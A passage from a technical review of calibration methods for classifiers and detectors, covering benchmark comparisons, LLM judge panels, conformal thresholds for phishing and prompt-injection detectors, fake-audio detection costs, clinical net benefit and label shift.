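| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 1.81 | −16.22 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.26 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.16 | 0.60 | 1.02 |

Quantile binning sorts the calibration scores, cuts them into ten groups of about equal size, and replaces each score with the share of positives in its group. It improved ECE more than any other method in the benchmark, but it also worsened the Brier score the most and lowered accuracy by 0.58 percentage points. The method produces at most ten different probabilities, each an average over many inputs, which leaves little miscalibration for ECE to measure. But merging the scores within each group raises the refinement error.

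Log loss has a different problem. If a group contains no positives in the calibration set, binning gives every later input in that group a probability of exactly 0, and a single positive among them adds an enormous loss. Isotonic regression also outputs exact zeros and ones, and it had the worst log loss of any method on TabRepo.

Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth maps work better than step functions. Their best evidence is centred isotonic regression, which joins the middles of the steps with straight lines. With this change, the drop in Brier score grew from 0.23 to 0.30 on TabRepo and from 0.15 to 0.21 on TabArena, but shrank from 3.02 to 2.60 on the vision collection.

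A method's rank can depend heavily on the measure. On TabRepo, temperature scaling came 7th of 20 on log loss, 11th on Brier score and 18th on ECE.

### When calibration costs training data

All the models in *CalArena* were already trained, so the comparison did not include the effect of holding back labelled data for calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) included this effect in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, where they trained 21 types of classifier on binary datasets from TabArena. The uncalibrated version of each classifier was trained on all the training data, while the calibrated versions were trained on less because part of the data was set aside for calibration.

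The experiments compared five calibration methods, including beta calibration but not temperature scaling. Beta calibration lowered log loss in 67.1% of cases, more often than any other method, and by 13.7% on average. Venn–Abers calibration fits isotonic regression twice for each new input, once treating the input as a positive and once as a negative, and combines the two results. It had a slightly larger average reduction, 14.2%, but improved only 63.2% of cases. Platt scaling lowered log loss by 9.75% on average, but it improved only 49.8% of cases and made about as many worse.

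The gains in Brier score were smaller, at 3.9% for beta calibration and 4.1% for Venn–Abers. Large percentage reductions in log loss can come from a few weak classifiers that give the true label a probability near zero. The k-nearest-neighbours classifier did this often, according to Manokhin and Grønhaug.

The strongest classifiers gained little or nothing from calibration. Without it, TabICL, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, ranked first on log loss, ahead of all its calibrated versions. CatBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, and the explainable boosting machine, a related but more interpretable model, also ranked ahead of their calibrated versions. Beta calibration did improve the rank of TabPFN, another pretrained network.

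These results can't show whether the maps themselves failed on strong classifiers because, as Manokhin and Grønhaug point out, calibration changes the scores and also leaves less data for training. Changes in AUROC give some idea of the effect of less training data, since a strictly increasing map doesn't change AUROC. AUROC fell more often than it rose with every method. For beta calibration, whose map keeps scores in order, the smaller training set is the likely cause.

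The AUROC results also suggest that the methods weren't all applied to identical models. AUROC rose by 0.062% on average with beta calibration and fell slightly with Platt scaling, but the two maps should have given almost the same AUROC if applied to the same scores. Some of the difference in log loss between the two methods may therefore come from the underlying models.

Manokhin and Grønhaug recommend beta calibration or Venn–Abers as a starting point. *CalArena* gives less support to Venn–Abers. On TabArena, it lowered the Brier score by 0.16 (×100), compared with 0.25 for beta calibration. The choice of classifiers may explain the disagreement. *CalArena* used 11 of the strongest models available for those datasets, while Manokhin and Grønhaug included weak ones, such as naive Bayes, whose errors may need a more flexible correction. Venn–Abers also increased prediction processor time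 by an average of 140%, while beta calibration left it almost unchanged.

*CalArena*'s tests match the situation of an operator using a detector that someone else trained, because the operator couldn't have used the calibration data for training anyway. The disadvantage of holding data back from training, which Manokhin and Grønhaug measured, matters to a team that trains its own detector with limited labels.

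### The first tests of beta calibration

Beta calibration's early reputation comes from experiments by Kull and colleagues in 2017 on 41 public datasets. They turned datasets with more than two classes into binary tasks by treating the largest class as positive. They trained seven classifiers: naive Bayes, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a small neural network and two versions of AdaBoost, which combines many very simple classifiers. They ran five-fold cross-validation ten times on each dataset.

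No other method did significantly better than beta calibration for any of the seven classifiers, on either log loss or Brier score. Beta calibration was significantly better than Platt scaling for naive Bayes, logistic regression, the neural network and the original AdaBoost, all of which tend to give extreme scores. The two methods performed about equally well for the support vector machine and the other version of AdaBoost, which don't tend to give extreme scores.

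Calibration had both large and small effects on the original AdaBoost. On the sonar dataset, beta calibration lowered log loss from 0.941 to 0.404, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.440. On a set of satellite images, the raw scores already had a low log loss of 0.041. Beta calibration lowered it slightly to 0.040, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.053. Across all 41 datasets, the average ranks were 1.27 for beta calibration, 2.41 for Platt scaling, 3.12 for isotonic regression and 3.20 for the raw scores.

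The Platt scaling in this comparison works on the score s, and in *CalArena* it did worse than the version that works on logits. On TabArena it lowered the Brier score by 0.05 (×100), compared with 0.25 for the logit version. Temperature scaling also beat it in all three collections. A win over this version of Platt scaling is therefore little evidence of how beta calibration compares with temperature scaling, and Kull and colleagues didn't test temperature scaling.

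The experiments did include Platt scaling on logits, under the name "beta[a=b]", and a version of beta calibration that always maps 0.5 to 0.5. For every classifier and both losses, the full three-constant method was either the best of these variants or not significantly worse than the best. This supports using the full method as a default, at least on small tabular datasets, but it doesn't mean that the third constant usually helps noticeably.

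### Tests with a known answer

On real data nobody knows the correct calibration map, so an experiment can only compare average losses. Aavola's (2025) thesis, *In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification*, instead defines five true maps and generates artificial labels from each. It tests isotonic regression, Platt scaling, beta calibration, histogram binning and a simplified form of Venn–Abers, running each method 100 times on each map.

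Platt scaling and beta calibration varied little between runs but had large systematic errors where they couldn't fit the shape of the true map. Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers had lower average error, but their outputs were step-like and varied slightly more between runs.

This is nearly the opposite of the ranking in *CalArena*, where maps with two or three constants did best. Both results can be right, because an invented map can have any shape, including shapes that a simple formula fits poorly, while the maps that real classifiers need may usually be close to a straight line or a slight curve on the logit scale. A detector with an unusual reliability diagram may be closer to Aavola's artificial cases than to the average classifier in the benchmark.

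### Panels of language models as judges

Berta and colleagues list language models as a gap for future work, and the other comparisons above use tabular or artificial data. Li tested several calibration methods on scores from language models and reward models (models trained to rate answers). Panels of 38 to 174 judges compared pairs of answers. Li combined each panel's votes into one score, giving more weight to judges that had been right more often on the calibration data, and then calibrated that score. On the four benchmarks, the log losses were:

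| Calibration method | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.219 | 0.411 | 0.560 | 0.777 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.545 | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.378 |
| Platt scaling | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.777 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Beta calibration, no penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Beta calibration, with penalty | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

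The log losses that make beta calibration look dozens of times better than temperature scaling are implausibly low. Li clips probabilities at 0.999, so the lowest possible log loss is −ln 0.999 ≈ 0.001. Isotonic regression reached that minimum on all four benchmarks, which means it gave practically every correct label a probability of 0.999.

Because isotonic regression never reverses the order of scores, it could reach the limit on a mixture of positives and negatives only if every positive scored higher than every negative. That is very unlikely for these panels, whose combined score was only 74% accurate at identifying the better answer on JudgeBench before calibration. Accuracy there rose to about 100% after beta calibration, even though a formula applied to the score can't add information about which answer is better.

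The most likely explanation is that every label was the same, although Li doesn't report this. A method with an intercept could then get a perfect result by ignoring the score and always answering "positive". Benchmarks such as RewardBench store each pair as a preferred answer and a rejected one, so if the label records whether the preferred answer is better, it is always 1. Li shuffled the order in which the added judges saw the two answers, but then recorded each verdict by whether it matched the correct one, which would undo the shuffling.

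Li attributes the figures of 0.001 to overfitting and advises against using those two versions. But overfitting would normally raise the loss on new examples, and here it would have to produce the lowest possible loss. If the labels were all positive, the penalty would also explain why the recommended version did slightly worse than the version without it, because the penalty keeps the constants from growing without limit.

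Temperature scaling can't do this, because it never moves a score across 0.5. Its log loss in the table, 0.545, is about what an ordinary imperfect detector would get. A detector that is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence has a log loss of 0.573.

The figures for Platt scaling are inconsistent. On JudgeBench its log loss is 0.012 in the table above but 1.230 in another experiment with the same panel, where it matches the uncalibrated score. On LLMBar it also matches the uncalibrated score. Li suggests that the fit had too little data or variation. Identical labels could be another reason, since common logistic regression software can't fit data with only one class, and a program might then fall back on the raw scores.

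A similar fallback may explain a result about sample size. Li reports that beta calibration improves sharply at around 30 labelled examples, when there is supposedly enough data to estimate its three constants. With 20 examples, its log loss matches that of temperature scaling to three decimal places on all four benchmarks. Two different formulas are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so the program probably used temperature scaling for the smallest samples and switched to beta calibration above some limit.

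Li's main conclusion, that weak judges are worth keeping after calibration, may need rechecking for the same reason. The experiment should count for very little as a comparison of calibration methods. A fair version would randomly choose which answer in each pair counts as the positive and recode the votes to match. Including each pair in both orders would also make the problem symmetric, which is the most favorable condition for temperature scaling.

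### A detector inside a language model

Some detectors may need no calibration step. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector used with activation steering, which changes a language model's internal activations while it writes, for example to make the text less toxic. Applying the same change everywhere damages harmless text, so the detector estimates how toxic the current content is and controls how strongly to intervene.

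The gate at each steered layer is a logistic regression trained to separate the activations of toxic sentences from those of neutral ones. Its output, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the full change to apply, so an output of 0.5 moves the activation halfway. There is no threshold, so an overconfident gate would steer too much in some places and too little in others. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that the gate's confidence is well calibrated, and they use its output directly.

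This is plausible for such a simple detector. Logistic regression has an intercept, which keeps the average probability close to the base rate in the training data. They also reduced the number of input features before training, which makes it harder for the gate to separate the training sentences perfectly and become overconfident. But the gate is trained on activations averaged over whole sentences and scores one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They had no labels for individual tokens, so they couldn't check directly whether a gate value of 0.8 means the same thing for a token as for a sentence.

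## When does calibration change which inputs are flagged?

The answer depends on how the operator sets the threshold:

| Threshold | Example | Temperature scaling | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rank | a 1% false-positive rate, or the top 100 inputs | no change | no change |
| At a fixed number | 0.5 | no change | can change decisions |
| At a fixed number | 0.9 | can change decisions | can change decisions |
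| From costs | a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm | can change decisions | can change decisions |

Only with a threshold from costs does the operator need the probability itself to be right.

### Thresholds set by rank

Many operators set the threshold to fit their workload. A team that can review 100 messages a day flags the 100 with the highest scores. A team that tolerates a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold at a score that only 1% of labelled negatives reach. Both methods depend only on the order of the scores.

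Let g be a strictly increasing calibration map, so that g(s) > g(s′) exactly when s > s′. Temperature scaling is always such a map, and so is beta calibration if a and b are nonnegative and not both zero.

1. The map keeps the order, so the input with the k-th highest raw score also has the k-th highest calibrated score.
2. If that raw score is τ, the threshold after calibration is g(τ).
3. g(s) ≥ g(τ) exactly when s ≥ τ, so the detector flags the same inputs as before.

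The argument works for every τ, so the ROC curve also stays the same. A threshold between two adjacent calibrated scores adds no new point to the curve, because it flags the same inputs as a threshold set at the higher score.

The proof also covers thresholds that an operator finds by searching labelled data, for example for the lowest total cost. The search compares the same cuts before and after calibration and picks the same one. The threshold can shift slightly, however, if the software puts it halfway between two observed scores. Halfway between 0.4 and 0.8 is 0.6, but after temperature scaling with T = 2, the halfway point corresponds to a raw score of 0.615. A new input with a raw score of 0.61 would be flagged before calibration but not after.

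### Conformal thresholds

A threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on one set of negatives may give a higher rate on new ones. Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that limits this risk. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, applied one to email detectors:

1. Freeze the detector.
2. Score n legitimate emails that played no part in training or tuning.
3. For each new email, count how many of the n scored at least as high as it did.
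4. Compute the conformal p-value, (1 + count) / (n + 1).
5. Flag the email if the p-value is at most α, the target false-positive rate.

With n = 2,000 and α = 0.01, the detector flags an email if at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails scored at least as high. A low p-value means only that few legitimate emails look as suspicious, and it is not the probability that the email is phishing.

The rule assumes that a new legitimate email is exchangeable with the 2,000, meaning that all orderings of the 2,001 emails are equally likely. If there are no ties, the new email is then equally likely to take any of the 2,001 ranks. It is flagged only if it ranks in the top 20, so the probability is 20/2,001, just under 1%. Ties can only lower this probability, because the count in step 3 includes every email with the same score. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular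 set of 2,000 emails can still give a threshold that flags more than 1% of legitimate emails.

Bista and colleagues compared this rule with thresholds chosen on a separate validation set, using raw, temperature-scaled and isotonic scores. The target was a false-positive rate of 1%. They trained BERT, a small language model, for the task and asked two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for a probability of phishing. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

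| Detector | Distinct scores | False-positive rate: raw | Temperature | Isotonic | Conformal | True-positive rate: raw | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Bista and colleagues attribute the identical results for Claude to its having only 11 distinct scores. This explains why isotonic regression made no difference, but temperature scaling would have made no difference however many distinct scores there were. Temperature scaling also made no difference for BERT, which had 1,176 distinct scores.

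Claude gave few distinct scores, so the available false-positive rates were far apart, with one cut at 0.8% and the next at 4.0%. That doesn't explain why the validation set led to the wrong cut, the one at 4.0%. The set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so that cut should have produced about 68 false positives there, when the target allowed 17.

The likely cause is how the software handled tied scores. Suppose it found the 99th percentile of the legitimate scores and flagged everything at or above it. If that percentile fell on a score shared by 3.2% of legitimate emails, with another 0.8% above it, the false-positive rate would be 4.0%. The GPT-4o figures also fit this explanation, with 1.4% at the shared score and 0.1% above it. If so, the simpler rule of taking the lowest threshold with a validation false-positive rate of at most 1% would probably have produced the same cuts as the conformal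 rule. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that a raw threshold can reproduce the conformal one exactly, and that the conformal rule doesn't improve the ranking.

Having more distinct scores helped GPT-4o more than any calibration method did. When Bista and colleagues let its answers vary randomly and averaged three of them, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, from 33 for a single random answer. The true-positive rate under the conformal rule rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random gave a true-positive rate of 80.0% on the original scores, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on a random number, so an analyst who ran the same email twice could get different answers.

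### Poor detection at low false-positive rates

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* suggests that some detectors with a good AUROC catch few attacks at strict thresholds largely because they are poorly calibrated. The invariance proof rules this out for the study's main evidence, the true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. These rates come from each detector's ROC curve on the test data, so no strictly increasing map of a detector's score could have improved them.

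One detector, a logistic regression on text embeddings, had an AUROC of 0.803 on a benchmark with 1,993 attacks and 1,993 harmless prompts, but it caught only 6.3% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The fault is in the ranking, since about 94% of the attacks scored no higher than the 20th-highest harmless prompt. AUROC can still be good in such a case because it averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, and those below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range.

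The study also shows signs of a different fault, a threshold that transfers badly to new data. On the same benchmark, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model ranked prompts better than the embedding detector, with an AUROC of 0.840, and caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. But it made worse decisions at its threshold, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts) of 0.643, compared with 0.715 for the embedding detector. The thresholds used for these macro-F1 scores were set on 149 validation prompts from other sources, only 41 of them harmless.

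Calibrating RoBERTa on those 149 prompts wouldn't have helped, because the calibration map would have shifted the tuned threshold along with the scores. Finding a better threshold would have required information about the new prompts.

### When calibration does change the ranking

Isotonic regression can change which inputs are flagged because it isn't strictly increasing. It gives whole ranges of scores the same probability, so a threshold can only include all of a range or none of it. This is probably why BERT's false-positive rate in the email experiment rose from 0.8% to 1.3% with isotonic regression. Silva Filho and colleagues note that isotonic regression is also known as the ROC convex hull method. On the calibration data, it replaces each dent in the ROC curve with a straight line, leaving only the corners available as thresholds. An operator who needs exactly 100 messages for review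 can use the raw scores to break ties.

**Calibrating groups separately can change how their inputs rank against each other.** Suppose a detector gives 0.8 to 100 English messages, of which 50 are phishing, and 0.7 to 100 French messages, of which 80 are. A team that reviews the top 100 messages gets the English ones and finds 50 phishing attempts. With a separate calibration map for each language, the English scores become 0.5 and the French scores 0.8, so the team gets the French messages and finds 80. The order within each language is unchanged, so a team that sets a separate false-positive limit for each language would still flag the same messages.

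The effect can be large when base rates differ, as they did across the three benchmarks in Cherif's hallucination tests. Scoring each answer by its benchmark's hallucination rate would produce a pooled AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.688 for the best method Cherif tested, even though those scores couldn't rank two answers from the same benchmark. This works only if the operator knows which group each new input belongs to.

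**Combined detectors.** Calibrating one detector doesn't change how it ranks inputs, but it can change the ranking when detectors' outputs are summed or averaged. Suppose detector A outputs logits of 8 and −8 when the correct log-odds are 2 and −2, and detector B outputs correct log-odds of 4 and −4. If the base rate is 50% and the detectors' errors are independent within each class, the correct combined log-odds are the sum of the two correct values. A message that gets 8 from A and −4 from B has a raw sum of 4, but its correct log-odds are −2. If another message gets −8 from A and 4 from B, its raw sum is −4 and its correct log-odds are 2. The raw sums rank the two messages in the wrong order because A's overconfidence gives it too much weight.

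Logistic regression can calibrate and combine detectors in one step, by fitting a weight for each detector's logit and an intercept. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting fake audio, compares this with simple averaging. The test used two detectors on ASVspoof5, a collection of real and fake speech. One detector had learned from that collection and the other from a different one. The measure was the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false positives and misses are equally common:

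| Detector | Equal error rate on ASVspoof5 |
|---|---|
| Trained on ASVspoof5 | 8.1% |
| Trained on the other collection | 34.5% |
| Average of both, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 | 10.3% |
| Logistic regression on both | 8.1% |

Averaging let the weaker detector worsen the result, while logistic regression gave that detector almost no influence. The weights came from ASVspoof5's own development data, so we can't tell from this result whether the combination would work on audio from a third source.

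In the prompt-injection study, combining scores helped in some cases and hurt in others. On a benchmark whose harmless prompts resemble attacks, RoBERTa alone had a true-positive rate of 11.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. Adding several separate signals from hand-written rules raised this to 27.9%, although AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.762. Adding a single total score from the same rules instead lowered the true-positive rate to 10.1%. On a broad test of harmful and harmless prompts, the embedding detector alone caught 18.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, while a hybrid that passed its uncertain cases to a second model caught none.

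A difference in calibration between the two models could be part of the problem in that last case. If the second model's scores ran higher than the first's, harmless prompts that it rescored could have ended up at the top of the joint list. Calibrating each model before merging the scores would test this explanation.

### Thresholds set at a fixed number

When an operator keeps a threshold such as 0.9 and calibrates the scores, the effect is the same as moving the threshold on the raw scores. With temperature scaling, a calibrated score of at least t requires a raw logit of at least T times the logit of t. The table gives the raw score that an input needs to reach each threshold under three maps:

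| Threshold after calibration | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Beta calibration, a = b = 1, c = −2 | Beta calibration, a = 2, b = 0.5, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.988 |

With a temperature of 2, the detector flags fewer inputs at a threshold of 0.9 and more at a threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling never changes a decision, but beta calibration moves the threshold on the raw score to whichever value it maps to 0.5. Llama Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5. No temperature would catch any of those attacks at that threshold, but a calibration map with a positive intercept could.

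Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, ran into this property when they tested whether miscalibration explained false alarms in prompt-injection detectors. They fine-tuned two language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, as detectors, training each five times with different random seeds. They then measured false positives on 1,472 hard benign prompts, which are harmless but discuss subjects such as security or system instructions. These are the average results at a threshold of 0.5:

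| Measure | DeBERTa, raw | DeBERTa, scaled | DistilBERT, raw | DistilBERT, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.01139 | 0.00515 | 0.01137 | 0.00487 |
| Brier score | 0.0116 | 0.0108 | 0.0153 | 0.0148 |
| False-positive rate on hard benign prompts | 38.25% | 38.25% | 47.02% | 47.02% |

The fitted temperatures were 2.02 and 1.82, so both detectors were overconfident. Temperature scaling more than halved the ECE but changed no decisions, and Shire and Kim point out that it couldn't have. The unchanged false-positive rate therefore doesn't show whether miscalibration causes the false alarms. At a threshold of 0.9, the same scaling could have changed decisions, because a prompt would then have needed a raw DeBERTa score of 0.988 to be flagged.

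An increasing map can bring even extreme scores below 0.5, although Shire and Kim argue that none could do so for these prompts because so many score that high. In one DeBERTa run, 32.1% of the hard benign prompts scored 0.9 or higher, and an intercept of −3 turns 0.9 into 0.31. That intercept would also lower the scores of real attacks, and the decisions at 0.5 would be the same as with a raw threshold of 0.95.

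The better evidence comes from testing every threshold from 0 to 1. On the 872 hard benign prompts from public datasets, no threshold in any run gave a false-positive rate of 10% or less while keeping F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or more. For DeBERTa, the lowest false-positive rate that met the F1 condition averaged 22.6%. An increasing calibration map keeps the prompts in the same order, so it can't meet both conditions at any threshold either. To reduce these false alarms without missing many more attacks, the detector has to rank the prompts differently.

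The experiment also shows that a threshold's numerical value can mean little across versions of a detector. The threshold with the best validation F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 over DeBERTa's five training runs, yet F1 on the test set was about 0.988 every time. Few inputs had scores in the middle, so moving the threshold through that range changed few decisions. Shire and Kim searched for thresholds in steps of 0.002, which is too coarse at the top of the scale because it leaves no candidate thresholds between 0.998 and 1. After scaling with T = 2.02, the same range of raw scores contains about 20 candidates. Calibrating before such a search can therefore change the result by adding cutoffs that would otherwise be skipped.

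### Actual and minimum detection cost

An operator who sets the threshold from error costs computes it in advance and relies on the score being calibrated. Speaker recognition has a standard measure of the loss caused by inaccurate scores. The detector decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and its score is supposed to be a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more common the evidence is among matching pairs than among non-matching ones.

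The evaluation plan from the US standards agency, NIST (2016), defines the detection cost as

cost = miss rate + β × false-positive rate, with β = (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π,

where π is the assumed base rate. The best threshold for a correct log-likelihood ratio is ln β. This is the usual cost-based threshold in another form: flagging pays when the odds of a match are at least C_FP / C_FN, and those odds are the likelihood ratio times π / (1 − π). With equal costs and a base rate of 1%, β is 99 and the threshold is 4.6.

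NIST computes both an actual and a minimum detection cost. The actual cost uses the threshold ln β, which is known before the test, while the minimum cost uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost on the test data. A strictly increasing calibration map can lower the actual cost but not the minimum. *An Introduction to Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Recognition Systems* makes the same distinction, describing discrimination as the shape and position of the error curve and calibration as how well the detector's threshold was set.

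The gap between the actual and minimum costs measures the harm miscalibration does at that threshold. *QBFF* (2026), a study of fake-speech detection, uses this definition for a system in which accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a real speaker. In the three-logit phishing example, when a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, the raw scores have an actual cost of 188 and a minimum of 88, so miscalibration adds 100. The gap slightly overstates the harm on small test sets because the minimum uses the test labels to pick the threshold, so even a perfectly calibrated detector will usually have a small gap.

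The fake-audio toolkit gives an example of how much calibration can save. The raw scores should already have been calibrated, since *WeDefense* had corrected them for the mix of real and fake speech in the training data. Logistic regression on the log-likelihood ratio, which is a form of Platt scaling on logits, still lowered the actual cost substantially:

| Detector | Data | Actual cost, raw | Actual cost, calibrated |
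|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | development | 0.741 | 0.283 |
| ResNet18 | evaluation | 0.887 | 0.723 |
| SSL-MHFA | development | 0.121 | 0.047 |
| SSL-MHFA | evaluation | 0.417 | 0.224 |

The evaluation rows are the fair test because the calibration was fitted to the development data. For SSL-MHFA, a detector built on a pretrained speech model, calibration removed almost half of the cost without changing the order of any scores. *WeDefense* gives overfitting and differences between training and test data as possible reasons for the poor raw calibration. Without the minimum cost, we can't tell how much of the remaining cost of 0.224 comes from miscalibration and how much from ranking errors.

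### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers ask a similar question about risk models: would patients be better off if doctors followed the model than if they treated everyone, or no one? Net benefit answers it by counting true positives and subtracting a penalty for false positives. With N patients and a risk threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives)/N − (false positives)/N × t/(1 − t).

A doctor who treats patients whose risk is at least 20% accepts four false positives for each true positive, so each false positive counts as a quarter of a true positive. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Multiplying net benefit by N and by the loss from a miss gives the total loss avoided compared with flagging nothing.

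Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, simulated models with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998 and base rates of 1%, 20% and 70%. They started from correct probabilities and distorted them by changing the intercept or slope of the log-odds, which preserves the ranking. Miscalibration generally lowered net benefit, except at thresholds where the distorted probability was still correct. The loss was smaller when the model ranked patients well or when the threshold was close to the base rate.

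Some distorted models did worse than treating everyone or no one. This happened when a model overestimated risk and the threshold was above the base rate, or underestimated risk and the threshold was below it. Overconfident models could do worse at thresholds on either side of the base rate, but underconfident models never did. For example, at a threshold below the base rate, an underconfident model leads to treating too many patients, but the few left untreated do have risks below the threshold.

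The reason is clearer if net benefit is written in terms of precision:

net benefit = (share flagged) × (precision − t) / (1 − t).

Net benefit is negative exactly when precision is below the threshold t. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* uses this relationship to explain how overestimated risks cause harm. They add people whose real risk is below t to the treated group, which can pull the group's precision below t. In a small sample, precision can also fall below t by chance.

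One of the real examples Van Calster and Vickers found was a model that predicted whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign, in which case surgery would bring no benefit. They fitted it to 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and tested it on patients in Indiana, where 27% did. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the slope of the log-odds was 0.53, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.9. At thresholds up to 0.15, the model was worse than classifying everyone as benign, and between 0.65 and 0.90 it was worse than classifying no one as benign. Recalibration removed the harm in both ranges, but they fitted and evaluated the correction on the same Indiana patients.

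An operator with one fixed threshold doesn't need calibration at every score. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that if true risk rises with the score, a model has the highest net benefit of all its recalibrated versions exactly when it is calibrated at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1, an input scored at 0.95 is flagged even if its score should have been 0.80. When positives are rare and misses are much worse than false alarms, a calibration method should therefore be judged mainly on low probabilities, where temperature scaling's lack of an intercept can do the most harm.

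### Calibration measured by decision loss

Recent theoretical work extends the idea to decisions whose payoffs aren't known in advance. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures the payoff lost in a single decision task by trusting the detector's probabilities instead of the true share of positives at each score. Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu proposed in 2024, is the largest such loss over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) states that a predictor is calibrated if and only if this kind of loss is zero for every task.

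ECE puts an upper limit on the loss, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) calls the limit loose. To see why for a binary detector, let a false alarm cost t and a miss cost 1 − t, which makes t the cost-based threshold. If a group of inputs has score s and true share of positives C, the detector makes the wrong decision about it only when t lies between s and C. The loss per input is then |C − t|, which is at most |C − s|, the group's contribution to ECE. A single threshold also rarely lies between s and C for every group, so the total loss is usually well below the ECE.

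A calibration method can therefore improve one measure and worsen the other. In the three-logit example, temperature scaling raises the ECE from 0.075 to 0.099 but lowers the worst loss at any threshold from 0.038 to 0.035.

Decision loss is harder to estimate from a sample when nearly every input has its own score, because the true share of positives at each score is then unknown. One solution is to compare the detector only with versions of itself that a limited set of maps could produce. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that for increasing maps, this loss is small exactly when the probabilities above and below every cutoff add up to roughly the number of positives there. The Kuiper measure in *CalArena* checks nearly the same thing, and having an intercept helped more on this measure than on any other. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026)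 removes the restriction on maps and introduces what it describes as the first measure that both bounds the loss for any decision-maker and can be estimated from a small sample.

These worst-case measures are most useful to a company that sells a detector to customers with different error costs. An operator that knows its own error costs can use the gap between actual and minimum cost, which is simpler and evaluates only the threshold in use.

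## What happens to a calibrated threshold when the data change?

A calibrated threshold stays correct only while new inputs resemble the calibration set. If only the base rate changes, adding one constant to the log-odds restores calibration. A constant can't correct for a change in the inputs themselves, so the operator usually needs new labels in that case.

### A change in the base rate alone

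Label shift is a change in the base rate that leaves the score distribution within each class, positive and negative, unchanged. A phishing wave causes label shift if more phishing emails arrive but they look the same as before.

Label shift leaves each score's likelihood ratio alone and changes only the base-rate odds that multiply it. If the base rate goes from π to π′,

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π)).

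Suppose a detector is calibrated on data where half of all messages are attacks, and it gives a message a probability of 0.9, or log-odds of 2.20. If the base rate drops to 1%, the correction subtracts 4.60 from the log-odds, leaving −2.40, a probability of 0.083.

| Probability at a 50% base rate | At 10% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
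| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Even an ideal classifier needs this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives a two-class example in which the share of positives rises from 50% to 80%. A classifier that outputs the true probabilities for the first population is miscalibrated on the second.

The correction doesn't remove existing errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size, while the error in the probability may grow or shrink. If the detector had reported 0.95 when it should have reported 0.9, the corrected probability at a 1% base rate would be 0.16, almost double the right value of 0.083.

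Instead of adjusting the probabilities, an operator can move the threshold, which *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes is equivalent for two classes. When both errors cost the same, Silva Filho and colleagues give the new threshold as r/(r + r′), where r and r′ are the old and new ratios of positives to negatives. Going from equal numbers to four positives per negative lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, while going to a 1% base rate raises it to 0.99. If the costs are unequal and call for a threshold of 0.1, the shift to a 1% base rate would make it 0.917 on the unadjusted probabilities.

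### Fixed error rates, falling precision

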